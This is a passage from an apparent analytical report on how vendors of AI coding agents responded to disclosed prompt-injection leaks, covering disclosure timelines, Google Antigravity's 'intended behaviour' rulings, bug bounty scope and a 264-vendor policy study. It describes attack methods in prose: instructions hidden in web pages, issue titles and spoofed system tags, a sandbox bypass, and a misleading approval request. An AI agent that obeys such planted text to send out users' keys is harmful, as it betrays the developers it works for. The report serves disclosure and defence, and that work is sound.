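The best-documented explanation for an unanswered report comes from a different product, the open-source coding agent OpenCode. One of its maintainers, thdxr, explained on the forum Hacker News that the researchers had written to an address from another project that nobody monitored. OpenCode's main project had no file telling researchers where to report. The maintainer blamed his own inexperience, mentioned hundreds of new issues a day, and said the team fixed the flaw as soon as it heard. His account is more believable because it makes him look careless, and people rarely invent explanations that do that. OpenHands and Cline probably had a similar problem, although they did offer a reporting form, which nobody seems to have monitored. The explanation doesn't fit Cognition well, since it acknowledged its report.

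Windsurf's sale to Cognition in July 2025 may partly explain why it left reports unanswered. But HiddenLayer was still waiting in September, and Cognition also left Rehberger's questions about Devin unanswered. On 12 October 2025, OX Security wrote to Windsurf and Cursor about outdated browser components in both editors, a conventional security problem. Cursor replied, but Windsurf had not done so when OX Security published. This suggests that Windsurf's trouble with reports went beyond any doubts about prompt injection.

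A vendor may also disagree that the leak is a flaw, but then it can say so. OpenAI closed a report from PromptArmor about an image leak in its log viewer as "Not applicable" after four follow-ups. PromptArmor disliked the decision but could dispute it in public. Of the five vendors, Windsurf came closest to disagreeing when it told Tenable about existing mitigations. Cognition's view is not on record.

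Windsurf said it was thinking through a solution, which implied that the fix was hard to design. Tenable offered a simple one, which was to ask the user before the agent opens a web page. Anthropic and AWS had made that kind of change within weeks for commands that look up domain names. But agents open web pages far more often than they run those commands, so the change would have interrupted Windsurf's users much more often.

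### When the deadline passes

In these cases researchers published both well before and well after the customary 90 days.

| Report | Reported by | Days until publication | Vendor's last word before then |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | Rehberger | 149 | Someone would look at the report |
| Devin | Rehberger | 122 | Acknowledged receipt |
| Windsurf | Tenable | 91 | Still thinking through a solution |
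| Cline, image leak | Rehberger | Over 90 | Closed the public ticket |
| Windsurf | Rehberger | About 90 | Acknowledged receipt |
| Jules | Rehberger | 84 | Asked to see the posts in advance |
| Windsurf | HiddenLayer | 77 | None |
| Cline, issue bot | Khan | 39 | None |

Rehberger mentions 120 days in the Devin posts as the time that had passed, to show that he had waited longer than he needed to. He does not present it as a second standard. A deadline can put pressure on a vendor only if the vendor knows the date, and Tenable reminded Windsurf twice in October that it would publish on the 13th.

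The main argument for publishing an unfixed leak is that customers who know about it can act, by keeping production keys away from the agent or no longer giving it strangers' code. Secrecy also protects them less than it seems to, because a criminal could find the same leak. Tenable and HiddenLayer both reported their Windsurf leaks before Rehberger had published anything about the product, so three teams found much the same weakness within about nine weeks.

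However, a public post can give attackers a working method while customers have no update to install. The case people cite is Cline, in the last row of the table. Its developers ran an AI bot that read every new issue in their project and could run commands. Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* showed that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the bot by opening an issue, and from there compromise Cline's official releases. According to his timeline, quoted in a reply to a post by the Linux news site LWN, Khan reported this on 1 January 2026, tried three more times to reach the company, including a message to its chief executive, and published on 9 February without an answer. Eight days later, according to Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), someone used the flaw to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool. It installed another AI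 agent on the machine of every developer who updated during an eight-hour window.

The Cline case is a better argument against leaving a working demonstration where others can find it than against telling customers about the flaw. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's account, reports that Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes of Khan's post, after ignoring him for more than five weeks. The attack began with the bot, so the attacker probably got in before that half hour was up, and perhaps before the post appeared. By the same account, the attacker had found the demonstration in Khan's public test project. When Cline then replaced its credentials, it deleted the wrong access token, and the stolen one kept working.

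For Windsurf and Cline, Rehberger named the channel and showed that the leak worked, but removed the text of the injection because neither product had a fix. The omission slows down copycats but won't stop a skilled attacker, since by his own account the same injections often work on several agents with little change. He was also inconsistent, and showed the injections he had used against Devin and OpenHands, which had no announced fix either.

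### What happened after publication

Publication got replies quickly. Evidence of repairs is much thinner.

| Product | Last known state of the reported leak | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Devin | No announced fix, but customers can restrict network access | November 2026 |
| Jules | Not entirely mitigated | 13 August 2025 |
| Windsurf | No announced fix, but Cognition has removed the agent that leaked | 8 September 2026 |
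| OpenHands | Vendor had replied, no fix announced | 9 August 2025 |
| Cline | Open | Late August 2025 |

An old date in this table is a reason to test the product again, but it doesn't show that the leak is still there. Rehberger promised to update his Jules post if he learned more, and the post has no such update. The 2026 events at Cline involved its issue bot and aren't evidence about images in its chat window.

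OpenHands responded in public within days. In *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, posted on the company's blog on 14 August, Brennan (2025) openly acknowledged the general weakness, writing that merely letting an agent use a common download command exposes it to injection and gives it a way to send data out. The project's handling of reports has improved since, though unevenly. OSV's *GHSA-7h8w-hj9j-8rjw* (2026) is a proper advisory, with a fix, for a different flaw in March 2026. For another flaw, *CVE-2026-19022* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, notes that the vendor deleted the original report from GitHub and that the affected file apparently disappeared in a later version. Neither record concerns the image leak.

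Rehberger's December 2025 slides give fix dates for Claude Code, Amazon Q Developer and GitHub Copilot, but none for Devin. The first sign of change appears in Cognition's changelog (2026). From 17 July 2026, users of hosted Devin could set a session's network policy from the chat, and an entry of 10 September describes a policy that blocks destinations until someone permits them. This is close to the control Rehberger had requested 15 months earlier. He had also asked for the restriction to be on by default, but the changelog doesn't show whether it is. No entry mentions blocking outside images either, so a customer would have to check both.

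Windsurf wrote to Rehberger after he published his first post about it and promised fixes, but gave no date. Its release notes for the following weeks list little more than "Minor improvements and bug fixes". An entry from 24 December 2025 allows "lowering permissions" for the agent's web-fetching tool, which may be relevant, but the entry is too vague to show that a leak was fixed. An undated profile by the security company Adversa AI describes the web and image channels as still open, though it may only restate the 2025 findings. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30615* (2026) describes a new injection flaw from April 2026 that let an outsider run commands through Windsurf. Some of the original weaknesses also appeared in Google's editor Antigravity.

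Cognition renamed Windsurf "Devin Desktop" on 2 June 2026, and on 8 September it removed Cascade, the agent that all three teams had tested. Users who have updated are no longer exposed to the reported leaks through Cascade, but older versions still include it. Its replacement, Devin Local, needs separate testing. Devin Local seems to ask before fetching web pages, since a changelog entry of 28 October fixes a fault that had sometimes hidden the "Allow" and "Reject" buttons for those requests. The changelog listed a CVE beside a security fix in September, but it has never listed the CVE assigned to Tenable's report.

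## Testing the claim that a leak is intended behaviour

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, on 18 November 2025. Within about a week, five researchers or research teams had published flaws in it, and Google had told at least three of them that the behaviour was intended. Such an answer is more useful to customers than silence because it is a claim about what the product should do, which they can check against the product's settings and the vendor's decisions on other reports.

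Google's Antigravity inherited some of its flaws from Windsurf, whose code Google had licensed for some $2.4 billion. Rehberger checked Antigravity for the leaks he had reported to Windsurf in May and found them still there. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* shows the agent opening a file of keys and sending them out, once by fetching a web page and once by displaying an image. Rehberger also got the agent to run a hostile program, follow invisible instructions, and use connected tools without anyone's approval. His posts on Windsurf had been public since August, so Google could have read about the leaks three months before the launch. He guessed, as an outsider, that the launch had caught Google's own security team off guard.

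### "Intended" and "already known"

A vendor probably won't fix a leak that it calls intended behaviour, but if it calls the leak a known issue, customers can at least ask when it will be fixed. Google gave both answers about leaks in Antigravity, sometimes to the same person.

A researcher who goes by P1njc70r reported the image leak. Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, quotes the researcher as saying that Google was aware of the issue and "flagged my report as intended behavior". In an update to the post, Willison notes that Google was listing data exfiltration among Antigravity's known issues and working on fixes. Adam Swanda got a similar reply about a different flaw, in which text on a web page could pass for an instruction from Antigravity itself. His post, archived as AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), dates his report to 19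 November and Google's "Intended Behavior" reply to the next day. The reply linked to a known issue about leaks through images, which he thought was a little different from his finding.

*Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, reproduces a single message in which Google gave both answers. Google closed Mindgard's report on 21 November as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" and said it would not track the report as a security bug "as we already know about this issue".

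The label and the explanation contradict each other if taken literally, because a company has no reason to fix something that works as it should. Google's staff may have had few labels to choose from when closing a report. One hint of this is in a list of findings by the researcher ndevtk, where a report about Gmail is marked "Awarded $500, WAI". WAI is common shorthand for "working as intended", so Google seems to have paid for a report that it also classed as not a flaw. Customers should therefore give more weight to the explanation than to the label, and the most weight to what Google has published about fixes.

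### The known-issues page

According to Mindgard, Google's page had two entries in November 2025. The first covered exfiltration through indirect prompt injection, and said that the agent is cautious with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement", acknowledging that no security boundary protected those files from the agent. The second covered commands that an injection gets the agent to run. It applied only if the user had kept the default setting, which let the agent decide which commands needed approval, or had let the agent run nearly everything. Google wanted reports of cases where the user had switched automatic execution off.

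On 25 November Google widened the first entry. Its impact statement had mentioned only Markdown, the formatting language that the agent uses to display images and links, and Google added tool calls and "other means". Mindgard, which had kept a copy of the old text, objected that Google had made the change without telling it, days after closing Mindgard's report. The complaint about transparency is fair, but the new wording was more accurate, since Rehberger had leaked keys through a tool that fetches web pages, which the old wording didn't mention. The change didn't settle Mindgard's case, because neither version describes an attack like Mindgard's, which planted code that ran every time Antigravity started.

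PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes an attack in which a web page posing as an integration guide gets the agent to collect cloud keys and pass them to a second agent, which uses a browser to send them to an outside address. PromptArmor published without reporting this privately, saying that Google had already indicated it knew about such risks. But in the text that Mindgard copied from Google's known-issues page, Google put the browser agent outside the page's scope. Willison describes the page as covering the browser agent, which doesn't match that text. PromptArmor may therefore have skipped private disclosure for a leak that Google had not listed, and a report might have been worth sending. PromptArmor had also found three leaks that didn't need the browser, and its reasoning is stronger for those.

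The latest dated quotation from the page is in ndevtk's write-up of March 2026, when Google still invited reports from people who had switched automatic execution off. On 17 June 2026, Odson and Morris (2026), in *Faking the Pipeline*, described another leak from Antigravity through an image in the chat. They work for 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for generative AI. One of the listed channels therefore still appears to have been open almost seven months after researchers first noted that Google was working on fixes. A customer who wants to rely on the page should read the current version and save a dated copy, because Google has changed it before without notice.

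### Where Google accepted a report

Google treated a report from Pillar Security differently. Antigravity's Secure Mode restricts network access, stops the agent from writing outside the project folder and runs commands in a sandbox. *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026) explains that one of the agent's file-search tools ran before any of those checks. The tool also passed its search text to another program without checking it, so an injection could use a search to run code. Lisichkin confirmed this with Secure Mode on and automatic execution off, the strictest settings available.

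Google accepted the report on 24 January 2026, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. The fix came 52 days after the report according to Pillar's timeline, which starts on 7 January, or 53 days according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026), which gives 6 January. Pillar demonstrated code execution rather than a leak, though code execution usually makes a leak possible.

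| Reporter | Weakness | Google's answer | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1njc70r | Leak through images | Intended behaviour | Listed as a known issue, November 2025 |
| Swanda | Web text accepted as Antigravity's own instructions | Intended behaviour, with a link to a known issue | No fix announced, 25 November 2025 |
| Mindgard | Planted code that runs at every start | Intended behaviour, then reopened | With the product team, 25 November 2025 |
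| Rehberger | Leaks through web requests and images | Known issue, fixes under way | Open, November 2025 |
| PromptArmor | Leak through the browser agent | None, because PromptArmor did not report it | Open, November 2025 |
| Lisichkin | Secure Mode bypass | Accepted | Fixed, 28 February 2026 |
| ndevtk | Secure Mode bypass | None recorded | No outcome recorded, March 2026 |
| Odson and Morris | Leak through images after a misleading approval request | None recorded | Demonstrated, June 2026 |

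The table suggests that vendors accept a report when a restriction they promised has failed, and decline it when the default settings allowed the action. Google's known-issues page makes nearly the same distinction for commands. This rule also simplifies triage, because checking a report against a documented setting is much easier than deciding how safe an agent should be.

Mindgard's report is a harder test of the rule. Its attack worked with automatic execution off, the most restrictive review mode on, and a setting that should have stopped the agent from accessing files outside the project. Google should therefore have accepted the report, but it declined within 48 hours. It reopened the ticket on the day Mindgard objected, and on 25 November it asked which review setting Mindgard had used, which suggests it was now checking whether a restriction had failed. Google passed the report to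 the product team to decide whether a fix was needed, and said the flaw did not at first seem severe enough for a reward.

Google's confusion was partly excusable, because its documentation allowed the agent to use Antigravity's own application folder as well as the project, and Mindgard had planted its code in a folder of that kind. But the documentation gave the wrong location for the folder, so a reader could not tell exactly what Google had promised. The rule may therefore predict the final decision on a report better than it predicts the first reply. A researcher who is quickly told that a leak is intended behaviour can reasonably write back and name the setting that failed.

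The bypass that ndevtk found should be an easier case. Even in Secure Mode, the agent could change a project settings file so that the editor ran a program the next time it started. ndevtk quoted Google's invitation to report this kind of failure, but records no outcome. *RCE in Google Antigravity* describes a code-execution flaw that earned its finder, sudi, $10,000. He began with the background program that handles the editor's requests, which is supposed to reject any caller without a secret token. That kind of check is a conventional security boundary, so triage staff can recognise its failure without a theory of prompt injection.

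The second half of the rule works less well outside Google. Cursor and Sourcegraph both fixed image leaks, although neither is on record as promising to block outside images. Even Google said it was working to address leaks that its default settings allowed. So the fact that the defaults permitted a leak may explain why a vendor won't treat a report as a new vulnerability, but it doesn't show that the vendor thinks the product is fine.

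More cases became public in July 2026. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers research by Pillar into what happens when a program outside the sandbox reads what the agent wrote inside it. *Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI и Antigravity* (Antipov, 2026) lists those four tools as affected and attributes the problem to ordinary configuration files. A sandbox is a restriction that the vendor has promised, so if the rule is right, all four vendors should accept such reports, and any vendor that declines one would need to explain what its sandbox is meant to restrict.

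A bigger problem with using the rule as a standard of safety is that the product with the fewest restrictions would produce the fewest valid reports, because its vendor has made fewer promises that a leak could break. Customers therefore need to judge the reasons a vendor gives for allowing an action, and four come up repeatedly.

### The user trusted the folder

Before opening a folder fully, Antigravity asks users whether they trust the people who wrote its files. In that dialog, Google warns that the agent may take unsafe actions because of what the files contain, which can lead to data exfiltration or data loss. Developers already give a project's authors a lot of power when they run its build scripts, which can read files and contact servers without an AI. If a developer accepts that risk and then lets the agent follow the project's own rules, Google has a decent argument that the agent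 did what the developer permitted.

However, the developer has little choice about trusting the folder. In ordinary Visual Studio Code, the Microsoft editor on which Antigravity builds, a user can decline and still do most of their work. Mindgard found that if an Antigravity user declines, the chat shows a message that the agent is loading and never gets any further. Tenable had made the same objection about Windsurf. Because the product requires the click, it is very weak evidence that the user trusts the project's authors.

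A developer's trust in a folder also covers less than the vendor needs it to. PromptArmor's instructions came from a web page, and in one of Rehberger's demonstrations they came from a ticket in a project-management service. A developer can trust every file in the folder and have no opinion about the author of that ticket. Mindgard's instructions did come from the folder, but the code they planted ran even when no project was open, and it survived removing and reinstalling Antigravity. Trusting one folder doesn't amount to agreeing to that, and Google's warning about leaked or lost data doesn't mention it.

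The claim that a leak is intended behaviour therefore holds only in a fairly narrow case. The hostile instructions must be in the trusted folder, the damage must stay within what the warning described, and the user must have been able to decline without losing access to the agent. Antigravity did not meet the last condition when Mindgard tested it.

### The user approved the action

A user's approval must sometimes relieve the vendor of responsibility. Anthropic and AWS fixed their lookup leaks by adding approval prompts, and those fixes would be worthless if a vendor remained responsible for everything a user approved. When a prompt shows the exact command and the address that will receive the data, and the user approves it, it is reasonable to call the leak a user's mistake. Swanda's demonstration comes close to this, because the agent needed permission to write a file and he acknowledged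 that the request would show the user something was wrong.

Odson and Morris tested a case in which the user approved an action without knowing what it would do. They hid instructions in the title field of a web page that otherwise looked empty, and made them look like the log of a failed software build with steps for fixing it. The person playing the victim asked Antigravity to do what the page said. To follow the instructions, the agent had to read the machine's environment variables, find a planted key and display an image whose address contained the key. Before acting, it asked for approval to generate a "visual debug token", without showing any command or address. The victim answered yes, and the key appeared in the attacker's server log.

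The model wrote the request after reading the attacker's page, so the attacker could influence how the request described the attack. A prompt that ordinary program code builds from the actual command is much harder to influence, although that code can have bugs too. Gemini CLI's display, for example, could hide part of a command until Google fixed it. Odson and Morris conclude that a permission prompt protects people only if it shows the concrete command and destination. That seems right, and customers can easily check an agent by asking it to contact a harmless test address and seeing whether the address appears in the prompt.

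The victim in this demonstration told the agent to obey a stranger's page, much as developers do whenever they ask an agent to follow an installation guide. Google could object to that instruction, but a better objection is that the testers played the victim themselves. They proved that an approval request can mislead, but they can't tell from this test how many working developers would have agreed to it.

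Under Antigravity's default settings, the user might not see a request for approval. PromptArmor clicked "next" through the recommended setup, which let the agent decide when to ask for a review of its plans and which commands to run without asking. Rehberger found that the agent never asked before using connected tools, whatever the user preferred. In these cases the vendor can say only that the user approved the settings, and so agreed to let the model use its judgement, which is what a prompt injection attacks.

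In an unverified forum post from August 2026, *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user complains that the agent exposed secrets and contacted outside services with no specific confirmation step. The user asks whether this is expected when "approval mode" is enabled, and whether reading credentials and sending outbound requests should need explicit approval. If the account is accurate, Google could not defend these outbound requests by saying that the user had approved them.

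### The model is at fault

Models can't reliably tell a stranger's text from the user's instructions, so a vendor can argue that it has no bug to fix and that better training will reduce the problem over time. OpenAI reasoned similarly in 2024 when it classed false memories in ChatGPT as a model safety issue. Critics accept part of this argument. Odson and Morris write that no single line of code would stop their attack, and that training a model against one phrasing leaves many others. Swanda said he understood why a company might treat all indirect prompt injection as one underlying risk.

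This explains why the agent follows a stranger's instructions, but not why it can then reach a file of keys and an outside server without anything stopping it. That depends on decisions by the people who built the product. Rehberger's tests help to separate the two causes. Antigravity can run on models from more than one company, and he got it to download and run a hostile program with both Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, although both models refused some obviously dangerous requests. Since the attack worked with both, blaming the model is not very convincing.

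Some of the faults were in Antigravity's own instructions to the model. Swanda's post describes special tags that marked messages from the application. The model was instructed to follow those messages strictly and not to mention them to the user, but Antigravity did not remove the same tags from web pages. His attack worked every time when he included the tags and less often when he left them out. Stripping the tags from incoming text is routine programming, and it would have made the attack less reliable, though it would not have ended prompt injection. Mindgard found a similar problem with an instruction to follow user-defined rules without exception, since a downloaded project could supply such rules.

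Google is also in a weaker position than most vendors to make this argument, because it makes both Antigravity and Gemini. Its models still followed instructions written in invisible characters, as they had when Rehberger tested Jules, and Antigravity did not filter those characters out. If the product and model teams each leave the problem to the other, customers are left unprotected.

### The feature needs the access

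An agent is much more useful if it can run commands, because it can then test the code it writes. Antigravity's agent can also open the application it is building in a browser, look at the result and improve it, which Google promotes as a main feature. Removing commands and web access would close most of the leak channels in the Antigravity reports, but many customers would then choose a different product. Saying openly that a risk comes with a feature people want is more honest than promising a fix the vendor can't deliver.

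The argument that a leak is intended behaviour works for broad abilities but tends to fail on details. In PromptArmor's attack, for example, Antigravity restricted its browser agent to an allowlist of addresses, which is a sensible compromise. But the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. A developer might occasionally want that service for testing, but it is hard to see why every user's agent needed access to it by default. The browser would still have worked if webhook.site had been left off the list.

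The same attack got past a second restriction. By default, Antigravity kept the agent from reading files that a project excludes from version control, where developers often keep keys. This restriction applied to the agent's file reader but not to its terminal, so the agent used the terminal. A sandbox can hide those files from every command while the rest of the project remains available, so even if Google argued that a useful terminal needs to read files, that wouldn't show that it needs to read these.

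Comparable products also help show what a feature needs. According to ndevtk, Visual Studio Code's agent asks for confirmation before changing the kind of settings file that ndevtk used against Antigravity. Rehberger says GitHub Copilot shows developers what a connected tool has returned and lets them decide whether to pass it to the model. He also suggested that Antigravity let read-only tools run freely and ask before using tools that can destroy data or contact outsiders, though he warned that read-only tools can leak data too. If a competitor offers the same feature with a check, the vendor can still argue that the check is inconvenient, but it can't say that unchecked access is unavoidable.

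The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that Ari Marzouk had found more than 30 vulnerabilities, collectively known as IDEsaster, over six months in AI code editors and extensions, including Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot and Cline. His attacks combined prompt injection with features that worked as designed, and some of the same attack chains worked on every AI editor he tested. Of these flaws, 24 received CVEs, so a flaw can be recognised as a vulnerability even when it involves a legitimate feature. The count doesn't show how the vendors replied.

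Marzouk's attacks worked everywhere, which shows that the problem isn't limited to one careless company. But that doesn't support a vendor's claim that its own leak is normal, because customers don't necessarily agree to a flaw just because it is common, and several vendors have closed channels that others left open.

### When the answer is a warning

A vendor can concede all of this and reply that it warned people. During setup, new Antigravity users see a notice about data exfiltration, and PromptArmor complains that many AI companies now use such disclaimers instead of fixing the problem. A warning does have some value, because without it a security team might assume that the vendor offers protection.

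A vendor's safety advice is useful only if customers can follow it and still use the product as the vendor sells it. PromptArmor thought it extremely implausible that Antigravity's users would check every action and keep the agent away from sensitive data. Antigravity's Agent Manager lets a developer run several agents at once and check on them occasionally, so most of them work unwatched. The recommended settings also let the agent decide when to involve a person. Google was in effect asking users to closely supervise a product it sold as needing less supervision. A company could avoid this conflict by running the agent only on projects without secrets, but for many companies that would rule out most of the work they bought it for.

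### Questions to put to a ruling

- Does the vendor deny the flaw or admit it? If a reply contains both "intended" and "known", ask whether a fix is planned and for which version, and note the date of the answer.
- Does the ruling address the effect that the researcher reported? An entry about leaked data doesn't cover code that runs at every start.
- Which documented setting should have stopped the action, and did the researcher have it switched on? If so, ask the vendor to reopen the report.
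- Where did the hostile instructions come from? Trust in a folder can't excuse obedience to a web page or a ticket.
- Could the user have declined and still used the agent?
- What was on the screen when the user approved, and did the model write it? Ask for a screenshot, and look for the command and the destination.
- Does the attack work with a second model? If it does, ask what the product itself does to limit the damage.
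- What would customers lose if the vendor closed only the channel in the report? "Web access" is too broad an answer when the leak needed one address on a default list.

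## Finding out whether a bounty program covers the leak

Few AI vendors publish a definition of a security flaw in their agents, so the rules of a bug bounty are often the nearest substitute. Vendors write these rules to tell researchers which reports can earn money. Customers can also use them to interpret a vendor's answer to a report, because "out of scope" may mean only that the program doesn't pay for this kind of leak, even if the leak is real and serious.

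Google's rules are a useful example because they are detailed and have changed in instructive ways. Google (2023) published its first detailed criteria for AI reports in October 2023, as part of a program covering abuse of its products. On 6 October 2025 it announced a separate AI program, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) presented in *How we're securing the AI frontier* as a single set of rules and reward tables. With any vendor, checking first whether the program covers the product saves time. The next things to check are, in order, who wrote the injected instructions, what harm followed, how often the attack works, and whether the vendor already knows about it.

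### The product

Google sorts the products in its AI bounty program into three tiers. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the flagship tier contains the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications. The standard tier contains Jules, AI Studio and the less central Workspace applications. The third tier covers other AI integrations in Google products, with certain exceptions. Antigravity came out six weeks after the announcement, so these lists could not have included it. It seems to fit the third tier but could be one of the exceptions, so a researcher should check the current rules.

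A bounty program can stop covering a product even if the product hasn't changed. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its program for open-source software. Google said the reason was a sharp rise in automated reports, most of them invalid (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). Gemini CLI is open source, so anyone who finds a leak in it has to work out which of Google's other programs will accept the report. Customers can't infer anything about the leak from a rejection by one of those programs.

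A bounty program can also start covering a product after someone reports a problem with it. AWS added its AI products to its HackerOne program within days of Rehberger's private report on Amazon Q Developer in July 2025.

### Who wrote the instructions

Google's AI program covers attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval. SecurityWeek reports that it excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its own safeguards) and alignment issues, which on its own would seem to rule out almost every leak through a coding agent. Génération-NT's *IA : un bug bounty de Google avec jusqu'à 30 000 $* gives two examples of attacks Google wants reported: an indirect injection that makes a Google Home device unlock a door, and a leak that summarises someone's emails and sends them to an attacker. The exclusion therefore seems to apply to people who manipulate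 a model in their own session, for example by typing hostile instructions into it (a direct prompt injection), while Google judges an injection that harms somebody else by the harm it causes.

Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks support this reading. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that jailbreaks usually affect only the user's own session, that Google's staff struggle to decide whether two of them are duplicates, and that any model may have infinitely many. These reasons apply poorly to a leak through an image. The victim is not the attacker, staff can recognise the same channel in a second report, and one change to the product can close it. Because only the wording of the injection may vary endlessly, a researcher has good reason to describe the channel first in the report.

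### The harm

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products before the 2025 program, distinguish a vulnerability, which is a loophole that needs a fix, from an abuse risk, which is a product feature that can do unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. One of Google's examples of an abuse risk is an app that shows users which of their contacts have joined. If the app doesn't limit the number of lookups, a spammer can use it to build a large database of people. Google usually keeps such a feature and adds protections against large-scale misuse.

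An agent's web access fits that description well. Google could accept a report about it as an abuse risk, pay for it, and add some protection while leaving the channel open. A bounty is therefore weak evidence of a fix. In the 2025 program, Google put abuse and security issues under one reward panel, which awards the higher of the two possible sums. Researchers no longer lose money if Google chooses the less generous category, but the size of the award is now a weaker sign of whether Google thinks the product needs repair.

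The older rules also had a gap for data leaks. They covered injections that were invisible to the victim and changed the state of the victim's account or assets, but copying a key changes nothing in the account. A researcher reporting a silent leak had to argue that it fitted another entry, such as injections into tools whose output leads to decisions affecting the victim, or a general entry for anything that clearly qualified as a security or abuse issue. Those rules were in force when Rehberger reported the leak in Jules in May 2025. The newer program has a separate category for data exfiltration, so researchers reporting such a leak today should not need this argument.

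"Without user approval" is the part of the new wording most likely to cause disputes. In Odson and Morris's case, the victim approved a request that mentioned neither a command nor an address, but a strict reader could still say the user had approved the leak. A researcher can answer that objection by showing exactly what was on the screen when the user approved the request.

### How often the attack works

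Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, an attack that worked for the researcher may fail for the vendor's staff. Google gives two more causes in its post on the program's first year: closely related models respond differently to the same input, and later tuning can make a problem disappear and come back. When staff fail to reproduce an attack, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred tries, and even a clear video doesn't always resolve the question.

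Google's older rules set no minimum success rate for an injection. Probability affected the reward instead, and Google judged it by what the attacker needed beforehand and how likely the victim was to notice. That makes sense for leaks, because an attacker can plant the same comment in hundreds of projects with little effort, and a one-in-twenty success rate would still yield a lot of keys. But staff need the success rate, version and settings to test a report. If they know that the leak occurred in seven of twenty attempts, rather than "sometimes", they can judge how long to keep trying.

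### Whether the vendor already knows

Google's older rules gave no reward for issues the company already knew about. A vendor may have published such an issue, as Google did with some of Antigravity's leaks, or it may have an earlier report that outsiders can't see. In the second case, a researcher may receive nothing for good work and be unable to check why. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company now gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023 and links the increase to researchers' use of AI.

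For customers, a "duplicate" label means that the vendor had already received a report of the same finding. The leak is therefore fairly easy to find, and the vendor has had longer to fix it than the second researcher's dates suggest.

Google plans to automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn $10,000 or more in the Google and Alphabet program. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and at least seven days after paying the reward. The announcement doesn't mention the AI program by name. Even if the policy applies to that program, the leaks customers most need to know about, those Google pays for but doesn't fix, would stay off the public list.

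### Working out one reward

Google's AI program pays up to $15,000 for exfiltration of sensitive data from a flagship or standard product, and up to $10,000 for a third-tier product. The highest base reward is $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product. According to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, bonuses for a good report and a novel finding can raise that to $30,000.

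If the same factor applies to leaks, an excellent report of a new leak in Jules could earn $15,000 × 1.5 = $22,500. The same report on a third-tier product would earn at most $15,000. Under the older rules, Google paid at most $13,337 for an abuse report, and only when it rated both impact and probability as high. For high impact and medium probability, it paid $3,133.70 to $5,000.

These figures are all maximums, and the panel has discretion. Under the older rules, attacks that needed unusual action by the user could earn less, which could matter for a leak that starts when a developer tells an agent to follow instructions on a stranger's web page.

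Publishing early can cost a researcher the reward. Google pays only if it gets reasonable notice and time for a fix, though it also says "we buy bugs, not silence" and doesn't try to control what researchers publish. PromptArmor presumably gave up any chance of payment when it published the Antigravity leaks it had found without reporting them. A researcher may therefore have a financial reason to wait months before publishing.

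### How 264 vendors word their policies

Google is unusual in publishing this much. The broadest evidence on other companies is in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), the preprint of the 264-vendor study mentioned earlier on who decides what counts as a flaw. Piao, Li and Woods chose the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, because many companies claim to sell AI but hardly use it. They then looked for each company's policy in the standard files where websites state how to report a flaw, on bounty platforms, through search engines, and on the company's own site.

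The study found no reporting channel, not even an email address for security reports, at 96 of the 264 companies (36%). The other 168 had some kind of policy, but only 48 companies, 18% of the total, mentioned AI risks. Among companies that make foundation models, 48% mentioned them. The study counts a company that makes both a model and a coding agent as a model provider, so its figures can't show how makers of coding agents compare with the rest.

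Piao and colleagues divided the relevant text for the 48 companies into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages, and their agreement was high, at 0.816 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also used archived pages and platform records to trace 205 changes to AI rules between 2018 and 2025.

For someone reporting a leak, the most useful result is how often policies accepted or excluded each type of problem:

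| Problem named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | 9 | 0 |
| Authorization | 8 | 0 |
| Information disclosure | 7 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

A single leak could fit several of these rows. If a hidden comment makes an agent send a key to a stranger, the researcher could call it unauthorised access to data, a prompt injection, a data leak or an insecure output. No policy in the study excluded unauthorised access to data, while more policies excluded insecure output than accepted it. A report may therefore do better if it describes what the attacker obtained before it describes the technique. However, the counts are small, and the vendors that mention data access may be more open to reports in general.

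Vendors who explained their exclusions most often said that the reporter had shown no real impact (eight cases) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). They also said that the problem was hard to reproduce (five), low risk (four) or impossible to patch (two). Of the 33 bounty programs with public rewards for AI reports, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

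Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors as proactive about AI reports, 115 as silent and 103 as restrictive. Most of the restrictive vendors had no reporting channel, and only seven expressly refused AI reports.

### Policies compared with incidents and research

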